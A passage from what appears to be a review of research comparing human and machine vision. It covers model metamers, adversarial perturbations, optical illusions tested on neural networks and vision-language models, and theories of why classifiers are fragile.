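where *a′* is the layer's activity for the synthetic image. They ran 24,000 steps for each image and put no limit on how different from the photograph it could look. They used the image only if its activity matched the photograph's much more closely than would be expected for two random pictures, and if the network gave both the same label. A close match in one layer also carries through to all the later ones.

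The researchers began with 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guesses would be right about 6% of the time.

In ten standard networks, metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the last layers, although the networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise. People's wrong answers to them had no detectable pattern, so the images did not consistently resemble some other object.

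Feather and colleagues tried several ways of changing the networks:

| Training or design | Effect on how well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Some gains in middle layers, but recognition still approached chance in the last ones |
| Training on pictures with misleading textures | No improvement over standard training |
| Training on random changes to pictures | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
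| Adversarial training | Much better recognition in late layers, but still worse than for photographs |
| Filtering out fine detail before each reduction in resolution | Large gains in middle layers, little in the last ones |

People can often pick the right one of the 16 icons for a badly distorted picture, so the successes look somewhat better than they are. The researchers also tried smoothing a standard network's metamers while making them. This helped people recognise them, but not as much as adversarial training did. Similar tests with speech-recognition networks gave much the same results.

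### Robustness and recognisable metamers

Adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than networks without such training, but greater robustness did not reliably make the metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better than the second's.

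These results make sense because learning to ignore small changes does not teach a network to react to larger ones, as Borji's pictures also showed. Adversarial training seems to help with both, but probably for some reason other than the robustness that the score measures.

The standard test, which measures how well a network predicts brain responses, did not identify the better networks either. In each of four visual areas, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how well a network's layer predicted responses and how recognisable that layer's metamers were. Recordings from monkeys had likewise shown that networks that predict neurons' responses about equally well can differ greatly in how well they can be used to control those neurons.

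### Failures that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues next showed each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but they were better at recognising those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers from the visual models, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

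Much of what a metamer reveals is therefore specific to the network that produced it. People respond to these images much as another network does, which weakens the idea that all networks recognize images in one way and people in another. Reznik and colleagues' figures also weaken it, since robust classifiers agreed with people about as often as with one another. But people agreed with each other considerably more often, so they share something that the robust classifiers lack.

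If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers by cycling through a group of networks, taking ten steps with each, for 40,000 steps in all. Metamers from the late layers of four standard convolutional networks remained recognisable to networks outside the group, while those from a single network did not. The approach resembles attacking ten networks together to improve transfer, or averaging perturbations from 270 networks until shapes appear.

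It worked less well with self-attention networks. Metamers from a group of standard self-attention networks did not look natural, and other networks could not recognise them. Those from a group of robust ones looked natural, but other networks still had trouble recognising them. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more humanlike, but they relied on other networks, automatic measures of image quality and their own inspection, and did not test whether people could recognise the images.

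### The search can change the verdict

Many different images can produce nearly the same activity in a layer, and a search finds only some of them. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) show how much this matters by comparing three kinds of search.

The neutral kind, like Feather and colleagues' main method, only matches the network's activity. In one test, people judged whether the resulting image looked more like the original photograph or the random noise the search started from. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for images made with a robust ResNet-50, and 5.3% of the time for images made with a standard one. This test is much easier than naming the object, since an image can look more like a photograph than like noise and still be hard to recognise.

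Another kind of search also favours smooth, natural-looking images. These keep some of the original photograph's colours and patterns, so even a standard network looks more humanlike. A third search matches the network's activity while making the image look as different from the photograph as possible, according to an automatic estimate of what people see. With this search, Nanda and colleagues report close to zero agreement between people and any of the models, including the robust ones.

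The third search is the most severe test of whether a network ignores only what people ignore, and it finds failures that the other two could easily miss. But if every model scores near zero, the test can't show which one is closest to people, so Nanda and colleagues recommend the neutral search for comparing models. Even a perfect score on metamers would not show that a network sees as people do. Feather and colleagues point out that a program which only copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the original photographs, but it could not recognise anything.

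## Optical illusions and ambiguous pictures shown to machines

People discovered optical illusions by looking at pictures, so an illusion that also misleads a machine wasn't designed around that machine's weaknesses. Small perturbations and images that make two models disagree are found by searching for such weaknesses. However, the famous illusions appear all over the internet with explanations, so a model trained on that material may give the usual answer without relying on the image.

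### What counts as seeing an illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in different directions, and one line looks longer to people. A machine shares the illusion only if it judges the same line to be longer and stops making that mistake when the arrowheads, called "inducers", are removed. It must also be able to detect real differences in length, since a machine that can't compare lines will sometimes make the human mistake by chance.

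The duck–rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either animal. Neither answer is wrong, so researchers can't check a machine's answer by measuring the drawing. They can instead make a series of pictures that changes gradually from duck to rabbit and compare where people and machines switch answers.

How researchers test a machine's response to an illusion or ambiguous picture depends on what the machine produces. Some networks return a picture, so researchers can measure its pixels. A vision-language model takes pictures and text and replies in words, which may only repeat what people usually say about the figure.

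### Brightness and colour

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three very small networks to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blur and correct the colour of the lighting. They passed five classic illusions through each network. In four of the grey versions, the patches that people compare have the same value, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but look different because of their surroundings. The fifth is a staircase of even grey bands that look uneven near their borders. A network reproduced a patch illusion if the patch that looks lighter to people came out lighter in its output.

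The noise-removing network reproduced all four patch illusions. The other two networks reproduced three and reversed the fourth, the Dungeon illusion. Only the sharpening network reproduced the staircase.

Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose a network removes noise by mixing 80% of each pixel's value with 20% of its surroundings. A grey patch with a value of 0.5 then becomes 0.6 on white (1) and 0.4 on black (0). Sharpening instead exaggerates differences, so the patch on white becomes darker. In the Dungeon illusion, people see the patches shift towards their surroundings, as they would with mixing. But the noise-removing network also reproduced an illusion in which the patches shift away from their surroundings, so mixing can't be the whole explanation.

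The effects were fragile. The noise-removing network no longer showed the grey Dungeon illusion when the patches were 8 pixels wide instead of 4. Finer patterns also weakened the illusion, although they usually strengthen illusions for people. In most versions of a deeper network, adding connections that skip layers removed both of the grey illusions tested.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that illusions are by-products of ordinary visual tasks. Their results fit that idea, but each patch illusion has only two possible directions, so a network would match people on some by chance. Their follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), concludes that the networks' illusions may differ considerably in nature from people's.

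### Motion in a still picture

Rotating Snakes, by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) showed it to PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet's design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will see and corrects its errors. The training video had about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

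The researchers gave the network 20 copies of the same still picture and had it predict the next few frames. A perfect prediction would repeat the picture, but after about 400,000 frames of training, the details shifted slightly from one predicted frame to the next, in the direction people see the rings turn. In a picture with four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 in a control with the same colours in a different order.

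The predictions only partly matched what people see, because all four rings turned at once, whereas people don't see the ring they are looking at turn. In a later test, ten copies of the network trained on the same video varied widely in whether they reproduced the illusion, and none predicted motion in a grey version. The training video had a fault that made it play the same two frames in a row, according to a note published with the released models, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*. The team released a version trained on the corrected video. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) report in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* that networks of this kind separated a group of illusions from other pictures in a set of 1,500.

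Networks designed to measure motion mostly fail to reproduce the Rotating Snakes illusion, in which a still picture appears to turn. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these networks in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* They compared the motion each network estimated with a smooth rotation in the direction people see. They also shifted the picture to imitate eye movements, which contribute to the illusion in people. Most of the networks correctly tracked a disk that was really turning, but only one, modelled on the primate motion pathway, partly matched human perception of the illusion. It partly matched for the grey and blue-yellow versions but often estimated the opposite rotation for the red-green one, although most people see all three turn the same way.

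### Collections of illusions for machines

Computer-vision researchers usually begin with a large collection of labelled pictures. Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, tried to build one for illusions by downloading several thousand images from two websites and picking out 500 with obvious effects. A classifier learned to sort the downloaded images into the website's categories better than chance. They also trained an image generator on a hand-picked subset, but after seven hours it had produced nothing useful.

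They give two reasons. First, there are only a few thousand still illusions, perhaps of only a few dozen kinds, while a successful face generator of the time was trained on 30,000 photographs. Second, an artist can check whether a draft illusion works, but the generator had no way to do this. They suggest adding human feedback, or a model of human vision for the generator to fool, as Elsayed and colleagues had done in their attack on ten networks. The labels were also limited to a category and a page title, which don't record which part of a picture people misjudge, or in which direction.

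*BRI3L* (2024) avoids the shortage of illusion images by drawing them from formulas, though this works only for illusions that a formula can describe. It has 22,366 images of five types of brightness illusion, along with similar-looking pictures that produce no illusion. The researchers checked the collection with human viewers.

When vision-language models are tested on illusions, the risk that they have already seen the pictures is a bigger problem than a shortage of pictures. *IllusionVQA* (2024) includes pictures and descriptions from a well-known online collection, which a model may have seen in training. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026), Zhao, Lyu and colleagues tried to avoid textbook figures by gathering 650 real-world photographs, such as one of a van with a convertible painted on its side. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% of the questions correctly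 and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%. Letting these models reason before answering raised their scores by only a few points on most kinds of question.

A wrong answer in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the model was deceived as a person would be. When Zhao and colleagues asked models only to describe the photographs, roughly 30% to 60% of the descriptions supported neither the illusion nor the truth, mostly because they left out the relevant part of the image. The photographs also came from an internet search for optical illusions, so some may have been in the training data with their explanations.

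### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

The most useful control is a picture that looks like a famous illusion but isn't one. For example, if one Müller-Lyer line really is much longer, anyone who looks can see it, but a model that relies on memorized answers will describe the lines as equal.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made non-illusory counterparts for ten illusions, including an ordinary duck to go with the duck–rabbit. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the counterparts as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the counterparts as illusions. Ullman considered the human answers obvious and did not collect any.

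Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, extended the test to 27 illusions and 15 models. They altered each figure by ten amounts and made matching versions without the inducers. A model got credit only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without inducers | Altered without inducers |
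|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |

A model that always said "same" would score about 100% on the original illusions and 0% on the altered ones. GPT-5 came close to this. Its two scores average 48%, the same as Haiku's, although the two models behaved very differently, so reporting only the average can hide a model's tendency to answer "same" whether or not the illusion was altered.

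The last column shows that GPT-5 missed nearly half of the real differences even without the inducers, so memory isn't the only cause. Some of the changes were also too small for people to detect reliably. But GPT-5's score fell from 52% to 4% when the familiar figure surrounded the same kind of difference, so something about the figure must have affected its answers.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, this instruction raised GPT-5's score on altered figures by 64 points and lowered its score on the originals by 84. They interpret the change as a switch from memory to visual analysis, but a model that merely changed its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce much the same pattern. Careful comparison also should not have lowered the score on the originals so much.

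### Helping a model past the illusion

Image-editing tools sometimes help models. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) let a model draw lines on a picture, crop it and place parts side by side. They report that a model could reason accurately about positions in the picture and still reach the wrong conclusion from its own markings.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, processed the images to make them easier for the model to judge. To compare two circles, for example, their program removed the surroundings, flipped one circle and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size showed up as a ring. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered five times, and the majority answer was right on 98.6% of the original illusions and 82.4% of the altered ones.

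These scores are for the whole system, since the program had removed or weakened many of the illusions before the model saw them. Zha and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% without help on a sample of 63 pictures, compared with 98.41% for the full system. But no whole number of correct answers out of 63 gives 62.75%. All of their comparison scores fit a sample of 51, so the two figures may not come from the same pictures.

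### How a figure looks and how it is

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) is the most detailed test of newer models. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In some questions Watanabe asked which line is longer, and in others which line looks longer. In one version, Watanabe told the model that the lines were equal and then asked which looked longer "even so".

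That wording encourages the model to name a line, and a model might be biased toward the word "top". Watanabe therefore also reversed the inducers, so that a fixed bias would match the illusion in only half of the answers that name a line.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after being told the truth | Illusory side, among answers naming a side, after being told the truth | Illusions with a reliable effect, out of 25 |
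|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, minimal reasoning | 13% | 71% | 55% | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 3% | 81% | 77% | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, minimal reasoning | 0.4% | 89% | 81% | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, reasoning allowed | 0.6% | 87% | 85% | 16 |

All the models except Haiku with minimal reasoning seem to respond to something in the pictures. The pattern also resembles human experience, because the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them. But a model that had learned how people describe such figures could give the same answers, and Watanabe concludes that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

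Memory clearly affected some of the models' answers. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle that people see between three notched disks. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion for people, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. The models also gave the usual answer to versions without the illusion for two figures that seem to move and for the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral. Sonnet with reasoning did better on Rotating Snakes. It nearly always named the direction that people would see in the real illusion, though it said that the control rotated too.

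On pictures without inducers, both Sonnet settings almost always detected a real difference of 10%. Watanabe did not test real differences inside the famous figures, where GPT-5 had failed, so it is unclear whether these newer models would pass Ullman's test.

### An illusion that models could not name

Another way to rule out memory is to use an illusion that few people have written about. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a picture of a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. On average, the 131 people tested thought it would hit between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six answered correctly. Four models failed to name the illusion in 80 attempts. Five models given the task were right in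 only 2 of 299 trials.

The researchers scored errors from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom one. People averaged 4.15, and the models ranged from 4.91 to 7.78. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct dot was at the end of the column, so any mistake had to be in the same direction as people's. Someone who always chose the middle dot, or picked dots at random, would average 5. Three of the five models were within 0.2 of that, so they may not have extended the line at all. Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting the correct dot in the middle in future tests.

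Researchers also looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple program could read the correct dot from the part that processes the picture, with an average error of 0.61 dots, while the model's own answers were wrong by four to six dots. In the middle layers of the part that produces words, "1" briefly became the most likely number before "5" replaced it. The model therefore had the information it needed but did not use it. The researchers suggest this could be a bias learned from human descriptions, but it could also be a tendency to answer with a middling number.

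### Pictures halfway between two animals

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made a modern version of the duck–rabbit. They converted the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" into lists of numbers, mixed the lists in different proportions and used the results to guide an image generator. The 300 pictures ranged from 30% to 70% rabbit. People labeled each picture "duck" or "rabbit", and eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same set.

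The researchers fitted the answers with a curve,

P(rabbit | α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))),

where α is the proportion of rabbit in the mixture, α₀ is the point at which both answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply answers change around that point. With α₀ = 0.4 and β = 20, for example, an even mixture would get the answer "rabbit" 88% of the time.

People switched answers closer to the 50/50 mixture than the classifiers did. The classifiers labelled more of the pictures as rabbits, and most classifiers switched more sharply. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave similar results with smaller biases. Except for AlexNet, the convolutional networks, self-attention networks and a network modelled on the visual cortex behaved much alike in both series.

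An even mixture of two phrases doesn't have to look like an even mixture of two animals, so people aren't more correct for switching closer to that point. The useful result is that people and classifiers switch at different points in the same series, though this depends on how the researchers read the classifiers' output. They added up the probabilities for the relevant duck and rabbit categories and ignored all the others, so a classifier that assigned nearly all its probability to "teapot" would still count as choosing an animal. People may also have switched less sharply because they got tired or pressed the wrong button.

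### Pictures that divide viewers

Searching directly for images on a classifier's boundary tends to produce noise, so Wei and colleagues first asked people whether each generated picture was a digit at all. They then trained a network on the answers and used it to steer the generator towards borderline pictures that people would accept as digits.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial expressions. In it, 66 people made 22,450 judgements of 1,678 generated faces. Expressions suit this kind of study because viewers can reasonably disagree about which emotion a face shows. But as with the blends of two animals made with robust classifiers, a single answer from each person can't show whether everyone found a face ambiguous or different people clearly saw different emotions.

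Labels for ambiguous pictures need to allow more than one answer. *Do you see what I see?* (2025) provides over 200 generated pictures that can each be seen as two animals, and records both names, the area each animal covers, and the eye's position and direction. In the duck–rabbit, the two animals face opposite ways, so asking a model for the animal's direction as well as its name gives more evidence of how the model interpreted the picture.

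Image generators can also make "visual anagrams", which show one thing upright and another when turned. Hu and colleagues cite several studies of them. Turning a picture leaves its colours and overall brightness unchanged, so these can't explain why a viewer or a model gives a different answer after the turn. Other pictures look different from a distance because they combine the coarse shapes of one object with the fine detail of another, and people across a room see only the coarse shapes. To test a machine fairly on these pictures, researchers would have to blur or shrink them to match what a person can see from that distance.

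## Explanations of the overlap and of its limits

Perturbations made with standard classifiers shift people's choices in the direction the attacker intended, but they shift other networks' choices much more. An explanation has to account for both the shared direction and the difference in size, and most existing explanations account for one better than the other.

### Features that predict well but break easily

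*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations work by changing patterns that really do help to predict an image's category. Some predictive patterns, such as ears and tails, survive small changes to the pixels. Others resemble the weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, which a small change can reverse.

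They define a feature as a function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the category *y* is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push that average below zero by making the worst allowed change to every picture.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, the researchers slightly altered each training picture until a standard network classified it as a chosen target category, then relabelled it as that category. To a person, many of the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on an obvious dog. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

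| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same target for every picture in a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence because, if every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the test dogs cats and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% means the network learned something from the perturbations that is also true of real cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh later found that traces of robust features could account for a small part of its accuracy.

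The theory also explains transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. But not all adversarial examples work this way, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and a network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary pictures.

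Perturbations from standard classifiers should bias people slightly towards the target if people use fragile features weakly, and not at all if they don't use them. The paired-picture results favour weak use. However, those perturbations may also have contained faint outlines, which people use anyway. Dujmović and colleagues also found that people performed at chance on images resembling TV static that networks classified confidently. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Kim and colleagues that the visual pathway may filter out the signal in adversarial perturbations. They also cite brain scans by Han and colleagues in which the early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations and random noise, so at least some of the difference reaches that area.

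A learning experiment could better distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers could teach beginners to sort unfamiliar moths using altered pictures with randomly chosen labels, as in the middle row of the table, then test them on unaltered moths. The moths' ordinary appearance would not help beginners learn the labels, so anyone who scored above chance on the test would have learned from the perturbations.

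*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines the theory under other kinds of training, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. Learning without labels is relevant to human vision because people see far more objects than anyone names for them. If fragile features are useful mainly to networks trained on labels, there is less reason to expect them in human vision.

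### Patterns that involve many pixels at once

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to "higher-order statistics" of natural images. The share of dark pixels in a picture is a first-order statistic, and how often neighbouring pixels match is a second-order one. Higher-order statistics depend on three or more pixels at once.

Suppose a row of three pixels is always white-white-white, white-black-black, black-white-black or black-black-white, each equally often. Every pixel is white half the time, and knowing one pixel doesn't help predict any other, so the row has the same first- and second-order statistics as random pixels. Yet the number of black pixels is always even, so any two pixels determine the third. A more familiar example of such higher-order structure is a contour in a photograph, where several short pieces of edge line up over a long distance.

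Regularities in the training pictures are a plausible explanation for the overlap. The main evidence is that convolutional and self-attention networks, despite their different designs, both produced perturbations that shifted people's judgements by similar amounts. The networks shared their training pictures and the task of labelling them. The flipped controls also fit this explanation, since people found a picture more like the target when the perturbation lined up with the photograph than when it was flipped.

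This explanation is still broad and doesn't identify which statistics matter. It overlaps with the theory of fragile features, because a higher-order pattern can be both predictive and easy to reverse. It also doesn't easily explain the size of the effects. Robust classifiers learn from the same photographs as standard ones, yet their perturbations influence people far more, so the training method must affect which of the available patterns a network uses. A stronger test would be to train networks on pictures with altered higher-order statistics and check whether their perturbations stop influencing people.

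### Errors that are hard to avoid in high dimensions

Another group of explanations would apply to any classifier, whatever it had learned. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from ordinary mistakes. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and measure the share μ of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are, so the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

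d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change less than a twentieth as long as the noise.

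The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues usually found errors at about the predicted distance. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189 using a targeted attack.

A second result holds even when the boundary isn't flat. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose a person misjudges 1% of the noisy copies of a 224-by-224 photograph, with σ = 0.1. The noise has a length of about 39, but at least half of the copies would be within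 0.23 of a picture that the person gets wrong. If the person misjudged only one copy in a million, that distance would rise only to 0.48.

This reasoning assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same picture. Real viewers lose concentration and press the wrong button, so the set of pictures they get wrong can change from one look to the next. An experimenter could use each person's majority answer over many looks, but the remaining error rate might then be zero, and the result would imply nothing.

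The theory predicts that people should be harder to attack if they cope better with noise, and Ford and colleagues describe the networks of the time as worse than people at recognising noisy pictures. But the link is not strict, because they also found a digit classifier that resisted small perturbations but had not become any better at handling noise.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit for every possible classifier. They consider all pictures of *n* by *n* pixels with *h* colour values per pixel, each value between 0 and 1 in a finite number of steps. They call a category "interesting" if it contains at least one picture but no more than half of all possible pictures. For any number *c* above zero, the share of pictures in an interesting category that withstand every L2 change of length

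√(2 + *c* × √*h* × *n*)

is less than 2e^(−2*c*²).

For a colour picture with a side of 224 pixels, setting that share to 1% gives *c* ≈ 1.63 and a length of about 25. More than 99% of the pictures in the category are therefore within 25 of a picture outside it. Two pictures made of random pixel values are typically about 159 apart. Doubling the side to 448 pixels doubles this distance to 318, but the length rises only to 36, because it grows with the square root of the side. The length therefore falls from 16% to 11% of the typical distance, and this percentage keeps shrinking as pictures get larger.

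Dai and Gifford also give a bound that depends on how finely the picture records brightness. With *b* bits per colour value and a robust share of *r*, the L2 length is

√(2 ln(2/*r*)) + 2*n*√*h*/2^*b*.

With the usual 8 bits and *r* = 1%, this comes to 6.3 for the 224-pixel picture, or a root-mean-square change of about 4 levels out of 255.

To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone at a monitor who labels each picture or leaves it unlabelled, while a program stores the answers so that they never change. Nearly all possible pictures look like static. If the person leaves at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled, the labelled ones form an interesting category, and a small change can make most of those meaningless. Dai and Gifford compare this with line drawings, which add meaning by changing few pixels. Counted in whole pixels, the bound for a 224-by-224 picture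 is about 367 out of 50,176, enough for a thin line roughly one and a half times as long as the picture is wide.

The theorem's claim about "most" pictures is hard to apply to clear photographs, because it counts every possible picture equally and clear photographs are an extremely small share of them. In most of the pictures that a person would label, the object is probably only just visible through the static, so a small change can unsurprisingly hide it. The theorem does not give the distance from a clear photograph of a cat to a picture that people would misjudge. It also concerns changes that take a picture out of its category, which is easier than making a cat look like a dog.

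These results make some human weakness likely, but they don't show which changes to an image would exploit it. Suppose that a person and a network each misclassify an image at a distance of 0.23 from the same noisy photograph, but the two images lie in unrelated directions from it. The change that fools the network would then be little better than random noise at fooling the person. If people choose the attacker's target more often than chance, they must share something with the network beyond the fact that both make errors.

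### Feedback and viewing time

Unlike most image classifiers, the visual cortex has many connections within each stage, as well as feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which adding such connections made networks more robust.

If feedback corrected the errors in people, adversarial images should fool them only at first. But the small bias in the paired-picture experiments persisted when people had unlimited time to look, and the much larger effect of changes made using robust classifiers hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. In Yuan and colleagues' recordings from monkeys, the early part of the neural response was not consistently easier to shift than the later part. Feedback may still make people less sensitive to adversarial images overall, but it does not remove the effect.

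Veerabadran and colleagues mention other differences between people and networks that might contribute. People use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, and they see separate objects in three-dimensional space. The researchers cite studies reporting that networks can become more robust when they are trained on several tasks or made to represent depth and individual objects explicitly. These findings are about networks, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

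### Shape, texture and early experience

People recognize objects mainly by shape. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and adults name either of the two, they choose the one that matches the shape about 96% of the time. Standard networks typically do so 20% to 40% of the time. Since faint perturbations disturb texture more than shape, this difference would make people harder to fool, and would make perturbations from shape-oriented networks more effective on people. Viewers' preference for the self-attention images fits this explanation, although those networks relied on shape only slightly more than the convolutional ones did.

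The difference may come from a network's training data. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by a robust network remained useful. A classifier trained on these pictures was fairly robust even without adversarial training.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training pictures to imitate the development of human eyesight. Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images. The researchers used measurements of people's eyesight from birth to the age of 25 to work out how sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and colour vision improve. They applied these limits to the training pictures and relaxed them as training went on. In one version, each pass through the pictures represented two months of life. They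 imitated poor contrast sensitivity by splitting each picture into wave patterns of different fineness and deleting the weak ones, using a threshold that fell with simulated age.

In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs, this raised the share of shape-based decisions from 34% to 70–90%, depending on how severe the early limits were. The most shape-oriented versions lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under the strongest setting of a standard gradient attack, one version classified 39% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for an ordinarily trained network. All the tests used sharp, full-colour pictures, so the improvement came from what the network had learned and not from blurring away the perturbation.

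Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but contrast had a larger effect. Adding only the development of sharpness raised the share of shape-based decisions to 41%, while the development of contrast sensitivity raised it to 73%. The network also relied less on shape when the researchers shuffled the stages than when it went through them in order.

The study makes it plausible that early experience explains part of the human advantage. It doesn't show that infants become robust in this way, and Lu and colleagues caution that their pictures do not faithfully reproduce what infants see. They also did not report testing perturbations made with these networks on people. If the explanation is right, those perturbations should influence people's judgments more than ones from a network with ordinary training, and the paired-picture method could test this.

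More experience with photographs is not always enough to make a classifier match people. In their digit experiment, Golan and colleagues tested a classifier that used features learned from ImageNet, and it did not outperform the generative model ABS. The brain-scan study *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* likewise lists classifiers' purely discriminative training among the possible causes of adversarial images. Such training would help explain why people reject patterns that classifiers label confidently, but no generative model has matched people across all the tests either.

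### Making networks more like the brain

If robustness comes from how the brain represents pictures, copying those representations should make networks more robust. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to label ImageNet photographs and, at the same time, to match the responses of one region of the human visual cortex. No one has recorded people's brain responses to over a million photographs, so the researchers fitted models to existing fMRI data and trained the networks to match the responses those models predicted.

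Researchers trained seven networks, each guided by a different brain region. All seven resisted attacks better than networks without such guidance, and those guided by later visual areas were generally more robust than those guided by earlier ones. Two control networks trained to match brain responses to the wrong pictures gained no comparable protection, so extra noise in training does not explain the result. The order held under several attacks and when the researchers reused the networks to write captions. Guidance from later regions also made the networks rely more on shape.

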